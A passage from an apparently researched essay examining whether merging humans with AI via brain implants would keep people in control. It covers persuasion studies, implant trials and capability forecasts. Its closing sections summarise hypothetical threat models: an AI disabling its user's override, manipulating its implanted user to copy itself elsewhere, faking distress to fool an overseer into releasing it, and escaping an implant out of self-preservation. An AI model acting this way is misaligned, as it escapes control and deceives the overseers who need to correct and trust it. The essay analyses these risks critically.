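An ordinary stimulator also does not steer its user's wishes toward any goal. Deep brain stimulation can make someone impulsive, but no study has shown that it can make them want a particular product or policy. Adaptive stimulators, which adjust the current in response to brain activity, are somewhat closer to the proposed mergers. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised effects on personality and identity, and one worried that somebody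 might deliberately use such a device to manipulate people.

Nobody has joined an AI of this kind to a human brain, so *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model as a stand-in for the person. A second program read and altered the model's internal activity. Changes that suited the task improved performance, but unsuitable changes harmed it more. The experiment mainly suggests looking for this imbalance in future devices, because a language model is a poor substitute for a brain and the experiment measured performance rather than wishes.

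### When AI changes people's minds by talking

AI can already change what people want without an implant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

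Speed probably explains most of the difference. The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to replies of similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it. People were poor at spotting the false ones, as the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

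In this experiment, slow communication from the AI made people harder to persuade, whereas premise 1 of the merger argument treats slow communication between people and AI as the danger. An implant that delivered information faster might remove some of this protection against persuasion, although people would still need time to understand the claims.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A merged person would not normally spend months away from the AI, so its influence might fade less.

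Persuasion is much weaker when it has to stay hidden. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some of them got a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a specific basic-income policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation shifted support for the policy by 21 points.

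The hidden version had few opportunities to influence users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40 per cent of its users. Users also rated it slightly more biased than the unmodified chatbot and were less inclined to keep using it. This is good evidence that a company can't easily change people's politics just by giving a chatbot secret instructions.

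An implant would change several of the conditions that kept the effect small. Chatbot users choose most of the topics and can switch to a competitor. Velez and colleagues also point out that auditors can check a chatbot's text for slanted answers. An implant that contributed to its user's thinking all day would have many more opportunities to influence that thinking, and if it worked by stimulating neurons, it might leave no text to audit.

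The difference and independence tests also interact. If a machine changes the probability that someone wants an outcome, the probability of that outcome changes by

change in outcome = control × change in wish

With a control score of 0.6, a 21-point change in what people want changes the outcome by about 13 points, and with a perfect score of 1, by the full 21. An interface that carries out its users' wishes more faithfully therefore also increases the effect of any wishes the machine has caused them to have.

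### How the tests compare with meaningful human control

The most influential philosophical account of control over autonomous machines comes from the debate about weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that lethal force should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
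- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for it.

Having a human "in the loop" is not enough to satisfy either condition. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information or too few options to control the result.

Tracking resembles the difference test, since Baum and colleagues explain it as requiring that the system would behave differently if the reason were different. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count. The reasons could be a designer's or a lawmaker's, and a self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its driver interprets the law differently. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the account requires only some of the people involved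 to meet its conditions, and that it was designed for systems with clear boundaries, such as a drone or a tank.

An implant could therefore be under meaningful human control even if its user decided nothing, provided that it responded to its maker's reasons and somebody at the company took responsibility. That standard is reasonable for weapons, because the public wants some human to be in charge and answerable. It is not enough for merger, which is supposed to leave control with the person who merges, so the four tests are all about that person.

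Unlike the four tests, tracing requires that at least one person both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure in which programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for how people use it, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with an implant if the maker knows how often it misreads users, while the users accept responsibility without knowing this. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (2017) cites a survey in which most BCI researchers said that users are responsible for the actions and messages they produce with a device. That would be fair only if users could find out how much of each message came from the device.

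Neither approach guarantees good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to win an advantage is still in control of it, and a merged person who passed all four tests could still use the implant to rob a bank.

### Hard cases

Suppose an implant always acts just before its user would have chosen the same action. If it detects the choice forming in the brain and carries it out early, the user still decides, because a different choice would have led to a different action. The implant just saves a little time. If it instead predicts the choice from the user's habits, it is like the robot that makes coffee at eight, and its perfect record shows only that the user has been predictable so far.

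A harder case is a version of the implant that predicts even surprising choices and acts before its user has started thinking about them. It passes the difference test, because its prediction depends on what the user would have chosen, but fails the override test, because the user has no chance to object. The user has also stopped making these decisions, even though the results are what they would have chosen. If they lose the habit of thinking through such decisions, it will become less and less clear what the implant is predicting.

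A person who can only veto a machine's single offer can prevent results worse than doing nothing, but the machine chooses among the better ones. Suppose a room is at 14°C, its occupant would like 20°C, and the heating system's designers prefer 26°C. The system makes one offer, and if the occupant rejects it, the room stays at 14°C. The occupant will accept any temperature closer to 20°C than 14°C is, which means anything between 14°C and 26°C. The system offers 25.9°C, and the occupant accepts. They have used the veto sensibly, but the room is still almost as far from the temperature they wanted as before. If they could reject one offer after another without penalty, they could eventually get 20°C.

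A machine that selects the options can have similar power. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a message and the machine shows four, choosing one of them takes 2 bits, compared with almost 10 for a free choice. If the machine would have shown the same four whatever the user wanted to say, it has made most of the decision. A search engine also shows only a few of the pages it has indexed, but someone who wants different pages can enter a different query. Someone choosing a reply may also come to want one of the four because it is on the screen, as writers did with AI suggestions.

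Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. Tangermann reported in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that in 2025 Smith was using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to draft replies on X. Smith told readers that AI had helped draft the replies but that he took responsibility for their content.

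Smith can probably pass the difference and override tests for these replies. He can type with the implant, so he could write something else, and a written draft can wait for his approval. He does less well on the rule test, because companies linked to one man supply the implant, the chatbot and the place where the replies appear. Smith can stop using Grok, but he can't decide how it was trained.

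Independence is the hardest test to apply to Smith's replies. Maslen and Rainey argue that people often begin to speak with only a "hazy" intention, such as agreeing or raising a doubt, and find the exact words as they go. Someone moving a robotic arm can usually say whether it picked up the right cup, but someone with a hazy intention may have no finished sentence in mind to compare with a draft. Maslen and Rainey also distinguish responsibility for speech from ownership, meaning that the content represents the speaker's views and feelings. Smith accepts responsibility in his statement. Whether a reply expresses what he thinks depends on how much he had in mind before he read the draft, which an outsider can't tell from the reply.

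The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were almost the reverse case. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The intention to climb came entirely from the pilots, but it had too little effect on what the planes did.

On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the captain countered the software more than 20 times by pressing a switch that brought the nose back up, but the software could act again five seconds after he let go. Other switches could cut power to the motor that the software used, and a different crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 had to diagnose a system they had never heard of. On the second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, the pilots cut the power but were flying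 too fast to adjust the tail by hand. After they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again.

Both crews failed the rule test before take-off, since Boeing had set the rule and they could not change it. Boeing told airlines about the software after the first crash, months before the second, but this gave the second crew no say in the rule. Both crews also failed the override test. An override existed, and on the first flight it worked more than 20 times, but only for a few seconds each time. Before letting the aircraft fly again, the US aviation regulator required the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never push the nose down harder than pilots could counter with the control column.

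### If the machine is part of the person

A supporter of merger could reply that after a true merger, it makes no sense to test whether the person or the machine decides, just as nobody asks whether a person or their hippocampus remembered a birthday. According to *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, many accounts imply that an AI-driven implant integrated with the brain becomes part of the person, as an organ is. If so, there is no separate machine to take control from them.

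The best-known argument for a view like this is *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They compare two people on their way to a museum: Inga, who remembers the address, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it earlier, though they are less sure that this is essential.

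In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark applied the idea to current AI. He argued that people have always built thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts, and that they now need to get better at judging when to trust the new ones.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, something can be part of a person without being under that person's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone with agoraphobia who sees a person outside in need of help and knows they should go out, but can't. The phobia is as much a part of them as anything else in their mind. It fails the test of whether a different wish would have changed what they did.

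Otto's notebook also passes the independence test, because he wrote the entries himself. An AI might not pass it. Suppose Otto instead buys a notebook that updates its own entries, and one day it replaces the museum's address with the address of a gallery that has paid the manufacturer. He trusts the notebook automatically, which is what made it part of his mind, so he goes to the gallery without checking. If an AI can become part of someone's mind, it becomes more important to know who controls what it tells them.

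The extended mind thesis does support giving users more authority under the rule test. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a woman named Leggett, whose experimental implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She felt like an entirely new person and said of the device, "We became one." If such a device is part of its user's mind, a company that removes or alters it against the user's will does something much more serious than repossessing equipment.

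In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive merging with AI. She argues that this depends on which theory of personal identity is true, and that nobody knows which one is. If people are essentially their brains, replacing enough healthy brain tissue with AI components could end someone's life, even if the result talked and behaved as they did. If people continue through their memories and character, a large or sudden enough change in these could also end someone's life. An implant that adds to a working brain is less of a problem than one that replaces parts of it.

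If Schneider's worry is justified, whoever emerged from such a merger might pass all four tests and fully control the implant. But the proposal is meant to keep the person who agreed to the surgery in control, and it would have failed to do that.

A supporter could still say that the person and the AI would form a new agent, with wishes that belong to neither part alone. Even so, we could test which part decides by changing one at a time. Suppose the company retrains the AI to favour a different political party, and the joint agent starts voting for that party though the human brain has received no new information. The AI has then determined the vote, whether or not we count it as part of the person.

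This comparison can't settle whose judgement should count if a user endorses a choice with the implant on and rejects it with the implant off. Leggett might have disagreed with the obvious answer, which is to trust the person without the machine, because she had never had a self she could trust until she had the device.

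## Whether a person joined to an AI can keep up with AI alone

Someone with an implant could pass all four tests of control and still lose influence over the world if other people let AI systems act without waiting for a human partner. Premise 4 of the merger argument is that this won't happen, because a person joined to an AI can keep up with AI acting alone and the means of joining them will arrive in time.

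### The person's share of the time

A person and an AI might carry out a project in steps, with the AI working for 10 minutes at each step and the person then taking 5 minutes to read the result and decide what to do next. Each step would take the pair 15 minutes. An AI that made the same decisions itself, almost instantly, would take about 10 minutes.

If the AI becomes ten times faster, its part takes 1 minute. The pair then needs 6 minutes, 5 of them for the person's part, while the AI alone needs 1. An implant that halved the person's part would still leave the pair needing 3.5 minutes.

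| Speed of the AI | AI alone | Person and AI | Person with implant and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 min | 15 min | 12.5 min |
| 10 times faster | 1 min | 6 min | 3.5 min |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 min | 5.1 min | 2.6 min |

If h is the person's time per step, a is the AI's original time and s is how many times faster the AI has become, then

time per step = h + a/s

However large s becomes, the total can't fall below h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be split between processors limits how much extra processors can help. The person with the implant in the bottom row is 26 times slower than the AI alone, while the person without one in the top row is only 1.5 times slower.

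Halving the human part is also a generous assumption. If the person spends four of the five minutes reading and thinking and one minute typing, a perfect output channel would save one minute.

People can avoid some of the delay by deciding less often. If a person makes one five-minute decision for every 50 one-minute steps, the pair takes only 10 per cent longer than the AI alone, but the AI makes the other 49 decisions. The AI could also work on other tasks while it waits, but the person would still get through only 12 decisions an hour.

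### When a slower pair is worth having

A person who prevents mistakes can save time overall. If the AI alone succeeds at a step with probability p, notices when it has failed and tries again, it needs a/p minutes on average, where a is now its current time per attempt. A pair that always succeeds at the first attempt is faster if

p < a / (a + h)

When the AI takes 10 minutes and the person 5, the pair finishes sooner on average if the AI's success rate is below 67 per cent. When the AI takes 1 minute, the threshold drops to 17 per cent, or 29 per cent if an implant halves the person's time. At that speed, an AI that failed four times out of five would finish in 5 minutes on average, still sooner than the pair without an implant. As the AI gets faster, a person has to improve its work more to justify the added time.

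This assumes that a failure only wastes time. If the AI can't tell that it has failed, or the mistake can't be undone, trying again doesn't help, and a slow human partner who catches the mistake could be worth almost any delay.

Whether people improve an AI's work depends largely on which of them is better at it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

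The average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In identifying birds in photographs, for example, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

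Those AI systems are now old, and most of the tasks were decisions with a fixed set of answers. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The split still matters for premise 4, because a task moves from the first group to the second when the AI becomes better at it than the person.

In a more recent experiment, people using AI identified medical conditions far less often than the AI did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Three language models, since superseded, named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no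 better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

Part of the trouble was that users often left out important details. These would have taken seconds to type, but the users didn't know which ones mattered, so a model that asked better questions would probably have helped them more than a faster channel such as an implant.

By contrast, the clinicians who steered a wire through model arteries succeeded far more often working with the AI than the AI did alone. They were much better at the task than the AI, so this result also fits the pattern from 2024.

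### How human-computer teams fared in chess

Chess has a longer history of people working with machines that were overtaking them. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he promoted "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game.

In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at getting their computers to examine the right positions. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

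People remained useful partners to chess programs for a while after losing to a machine in 1997. They helped by recognising the programs' weaknesses, such as poor long-term planning, but later programs had fewer of them. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and take days over a move. Nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, so even an expert has very little chance to improve on a good program's play.

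Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine because the rules define winning, so nobody ever had to tell a chess program what they wanted from the game. The human skill that lost its value was choosing moves.

### What AI can do alone in late 2026

Software has followed a similar path, but faster. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

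The same update included work that relies more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful answers, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm.

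AI has already done better than experts at another kind of judgement, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In "TasteVal", Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had the model Claude Opus 5.5 make these decisions in eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

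Perhaps the results differ because an experiment eventually produces a number that shows whether it was a good choice, whereas a test of AI is useful only if it meets researchers' needs. People may keep an advantage longest in work that is judged by whether it meets such needs. Neither study paired a person with a model, so the results show what each can do alone but not how well they would do together.

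Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam estimated the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, first by extrapolating from benchmarks and then from data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If Naam is right, people still have a good deal to contribute to messy, everyday research, even where AI has surpassed them on tidy tasks.

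METR's exact horizons are also uncertain because they depend on human completion times, some of which METR had to estimate when nobody had finished the task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in those times. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

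### Reasons to keep a slow partner

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that a biological brain would be the slow part of a merged system and would have no clear role in it. The speed calculation supports the first claim, but the second is more doubtful because some human roles don't require speed or cleverness.

People can supply goals. An AI may be better than its user at finding a hotel, but the user still decides whether to stay at home instead. The AI may usually predict that choice correctly, but it has no right to overrule the person when its prediction is wrong. Choosing a goal also doesn't have to slow down every step, since the person can type it in a few words.

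The law also gives people roles that it denies to machines. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person. Courts can fine or imprison directors, which gives them a reason to ask questions before signing. With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

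Custom can have the same effect. A phone can now beat the world chess champion, yet human tournaments continue because organisers ban computer help and audiences want to watch people play. Patients, voters or jurors might insist on a human decision even after a machine became more accurate.

Such rules slow work down. In the example with a one-minute AI, the work takes six times as long if a human must decide at every step. Banks could accept that if the same law bound all their competitors. But two armies at war have no common regulator, and a company may be able to move its work to a country with looser rules. The reward for evading a rule grows with the delay it causes.

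If an implant halved the person's time, the work would take 3.5 times as long as it would with AI alone, instead of six times, so the rule would slow the work less. This is a sensible argument for better interfaces, but it makes the implant an aid to regulation, because the rule protects a person's place just as well if they use a mouse.

Companies could also cut the delay by having the person approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them. If the law demands only a signature, the person can click to approve in five seconds instead of spending five minutes on a review. The pair would then almost keep up with the AI alone, because the person would contribute only legal responsibility.

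### Who has an implant

Each of the main companies has implanted its device in a few dozen people at most. Neuralink, which is among the furthest ahead, had more than 30 participants in November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a trial called LINK, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. LINK is the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, meaning a late-stage study that can support an application to sell the device. People with ALS may be eligible. The implant is still experimental, and a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

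Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. In June the company was preparing for a pivotal trial in 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). On 12 November it paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation device in the United States, Australia and Canada because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Synchron had found no danger to patients, and the FDA had not ordered the pause. Ten people had received the first-generation device, and one of them had used it for more than five years.

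In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implantable BCI for sale. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes the device, Neuracle's NEO, which rests on the brain's protective covering and controls a robotic glove. Doctors tested it on 32 patients before it was approved. The first commercial customer, in July, was a man who had been unable to grasp objects since a car accident ten years earlier. Liu (2026) notes in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that most Chinese BCI companies are still in research, trials or early medical use, and have yet to show that their devices bring reliable benefits at an acceptable cost.

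Paradromics began human trials of its Connexus implant in 2026 and is still running an early feasibility study, which comes before a pivotal trial. The company announced in September that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neurone disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. Blackrock Neurotech, an older company, had far more users than Neuralink in mid-2025 (Cavuoto, 2025, *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants*).

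These devices are for people with serious illnesses or injuries. The British trial of Neuralink's implant, for example, enrolled seven people who found it very hard or impossible to use a computer, phone or tablet by hand, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. No company has announced that it has implanted a healthy person to enhance their abilities. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses implants for enhancement as a future possibility.

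At least one healthy person, the neurologist Phil Kennedy, has had electrodes put in his brain for research. He paid a surgeon in Belize to do it in 2014 to record the brain activity behind speech, as Daniel Engber reported in *The Neurologist Who Hacked His Brain* (2016). Kennedy temporarily lost the ability to speak. The electrodes gave him data to study but no new abilities.

His case shows why approval for patients would not settle whether healthy people should have implants. A paralysed person may reasonably accept brain surgery to regain speech, but a healthy person could lose the speech they already have and would need a large benefit to justify the same risk. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence from patients and found it fragmented, with small groups, incomplete long-term follow-up and little information from removed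 devices. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

The two-way implant that most supporters of merger have in mind is even further away. The German company CorTec has used one device both to stimulate a stroke patient's brain as therapy and to let him control a computer by thought. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* quotes its chief executive as saying that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first such case in the world. The stimulation was meant to help him recover movement, which is still far from having an AI contribute ideas.

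### Implant schedules and AI forecasts

In 2017 Elon Musk expected people without disabilities to be using brain interfaces between 2025 and 2027. As of late 2026, Neuralink has permission to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives the planned follow-up as 24 months after implantation. Unless regulators accept earlier results, the trial will run until at least late 2028, and longer if recruitment is slow. Testing in healthy people would require separate trials.

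Neuralink has also fallen behind the plans it once showed investors. According to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by enthusiasts, the company planned 11 implants in 2024 and carried out 3, then planned 27 in 2025 and carried out 16. The plans would have brought the total to 117 by the end of 2026, about four times the number the company reported in November, with another 499 people to follow in 2027.

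Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a different, harder set of tasks, so it can't be used to measure how far off the January forecast was.

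If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 2,700, during the 24 months in which Neuralink follows a single patient. A person would need well over a year of full-time work to put in 2,700 hours. A better implant could come out during that time, but human trials so far provide no evidence that implants improve nearly this fast.

AI might progress even faster, because it now helps to develop its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this had gone at one leading company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI probably accounted for most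 of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Naam's figures imply a slower schedule, which would allow more time to develop implants. A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is about five doublings, so at METR's rate ordinary work would lag by some 18 months. The lag could be much longer, since Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But in 2017 Naam thought it might take fifty years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, so even this sceptic about AI forecasts doesn't expect implants to arrive in time.

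Reading the brain without surgery could avoid the long medical trials. In December 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong user programjames predicted, in *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that staff at the leading AI companies would soon wear headsets that detect the brain's magnetic field. Older detectors of this kind have to be extremely cold, but newer ones work at room temperature. programjames estimated the cost at about $100,000 a headset, which an AI company could easily afford.

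programjames accepts that people process only about 10 bits/s and can already type that fast, but argues that experts waste much of this capacity translating their intuitions into words. A specification for an experiment can take hours to write, mostly because the researcher has to work out how to explain it. With a headset, the AI would write the specification and read the researcher's reactions to it, which programjames thinks would take minutes.

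This is a better argument for an interface than raw speed, because the interface would shorten the human part of each step without requiring anyone to think faster. But the post cites no experiment in which a headset detected an expert's intuition about a research plan. The sensors also normally need a shielded room, because the Earth's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times stronger than the brain's. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy et al., 2025), an experiment at Meta, used a full-sized magnetic scanner to work out what volunteers were typing and still got about a third of the characters wrong. Getting from that result to use in most of the work at leading companies within two years would require very rapid progress.

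Even if the headsets helped employees keep up with AI, the arrangement might not last, because the headsets could also collect the data needed to replace them. The post estimates that a company with a thousand employees could record enough brain data in about a year to simulate them. By then, programjames expects AI systems to be "faster, smarter, and more willing to work", though top experts would at worst still be useful for research on training and understanding AI.

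## Whether merging makes the AI itself safe

Premise 5 of the merger argument is that joining is safe because the AI part will not work against the person. The argument needs this premise because keeping up with other people's AI would not help someone whose own AI was working against them. Critics think the premise assumes that somebody has already solved the alignment problem.

### Why alignment has to come first

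Their objection has three steps:

1. Joining with an AI is safe only if the AI is already aligned.
2. If it is aligned, people don't need to join with it to be safe from it.
3. If it isn't aligned, joining gives it a closer channel to the person.

Merging is then either unnecessary for safety or an extra danger, and in both cases somebody still has to align the AI.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, looked for a clear explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found none. A user who can change an AI's plans is an obstacle to almost any goal the user doesn't share. Niplav therefore worries, among other things, that an implant letting people overrule an unaligned AI would give the AI a reason to disable the override.

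With a two-way implant, the AI might also steer the person. People have always faced manipulation through speech, but niplav argues that the brain is not built to withstand an opponent who can act directly on its neurons. An AI that engineers had confined to a computer could use its human partner to get copies of itself running elsewhere. Restricting the implant to a few brain regions wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the brain isn't made of separate modules, and the restriction would make the implant less useful. A read-only implant avoids this danger, but the AI could still learn a lot from it about how its user thinks.

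niplav assumes an AI that maximises a single goal, and the argument is weaker for a system that mostly tries to do what people ask. No experiment has tested it on a person. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes such research as infeasible for now, because the interfaces are immature and the ethical problems are serious.

Sceptics also cite the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that brain implants are a promising route to superintelligence. One of his reasons is that healthy people could get most of the benefits from computers outside the body at much less risk. As niplav points out, whether an implant could make a system superintelligent is a separate question from whether that system would be aligned. Bostrom's doubts count against premises 2 and 4 but don't settle premise 5.

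### What an aligned AI might leave unsolved

The claim that an aligned AI makes merging unnecessary is the easiest part of the objection to dispute. If an AI is aligned, people don't need to merge with it to protect themselves from its aims, but they have other reasons to worry.

One worry is that people will stop mattering. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a leading company who saw no alternative to AI ruling humanity permanently, and hoped it would be benevolent. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard this as one of the better outcomes. Vie McCoy, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in December 2026, thinks we are heading there. In posts quoted in *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026), McCoy worries less about "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, than about "p(zoo)", the probability that machines will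 keep people like animals in a zoo.

An AI could keep everyone healthy and entertained while making every important decision. Whether it counts as aligned depends on the definition of alignment. If people want to run their own affairs, an AI that pursues what they want would let them, but one that pursues what it believes they should want might not. Merging could give people a part in the decisions, though a law that reserved certain decisions for humans could do the same without surgery.

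Misuse is another worry, since an AI can be perfectly aligned with a bad person. Merging would do nothing to restrain that person and might make them more effective. Elon Musk's answer is to give everybody an AI partner so that no small group can dominate. Wide access might well prevent a monopoly, but people could have that access through ordinary computers. Wide access is also a poor defence against any weapon that is easier to use than to stop, because some of the billions of users would want to use it.

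Merging might help most when nobody is sure whether an AI is aligned. niplav suggests that someone with an implant could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot signs of trouble, such as attempts to hide information. But niplav mainly objects to relying on BCIs for alignment because they would only speed up people's work with computers, including work on making AI more capable. A person at a keyboard can already inspect an AI's workings or give it feedback. If an implant doubled the overseer's speed, an AI that became twice as fast would cancel the gain. If the work to be checked doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, even a tenfold gain would last only a year.

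An AI may also be able to manipulate an overseer who looks inside it. niplav imagines an AI that knows which tools people use to examine it and alters its own workings so that it appears to be suffering from a lack of freedom. The overseer might then let it out. This could also happen to an overseer using an ordinary screen.

### Whether closeness gives an AI its user's aims

Some supporters think merging with AI would itself make the AI safe. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if AI were part of us, its motives "would be intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if people had programmed them in. Strad admits that much of this is speculation.

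Merging an AI with a person doesn't guarantee that it will share the person's interests. Cancer cells are part of the body they kill. Musk's model for a friendly partnership is the limbic system and the cortex, which evolved together in bodies that needed both. D. Scott Phoenix's example is mitochondria, which can no longer live outside the cell. An AI that runs in a data centre and serves millions of people doesn't depend on any one of them for its survival. niplav adds that the limbic system is a poor comparison because it isn't a more intelligent agent with different goals from the cortex.

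Engineers could try to create that dependence by making an AI that runs only in one person's implant and can't be copied. This would motivate the AI to keep its user alive only if the AI cared about its own survival, which would also give it a reason to escape the implant.

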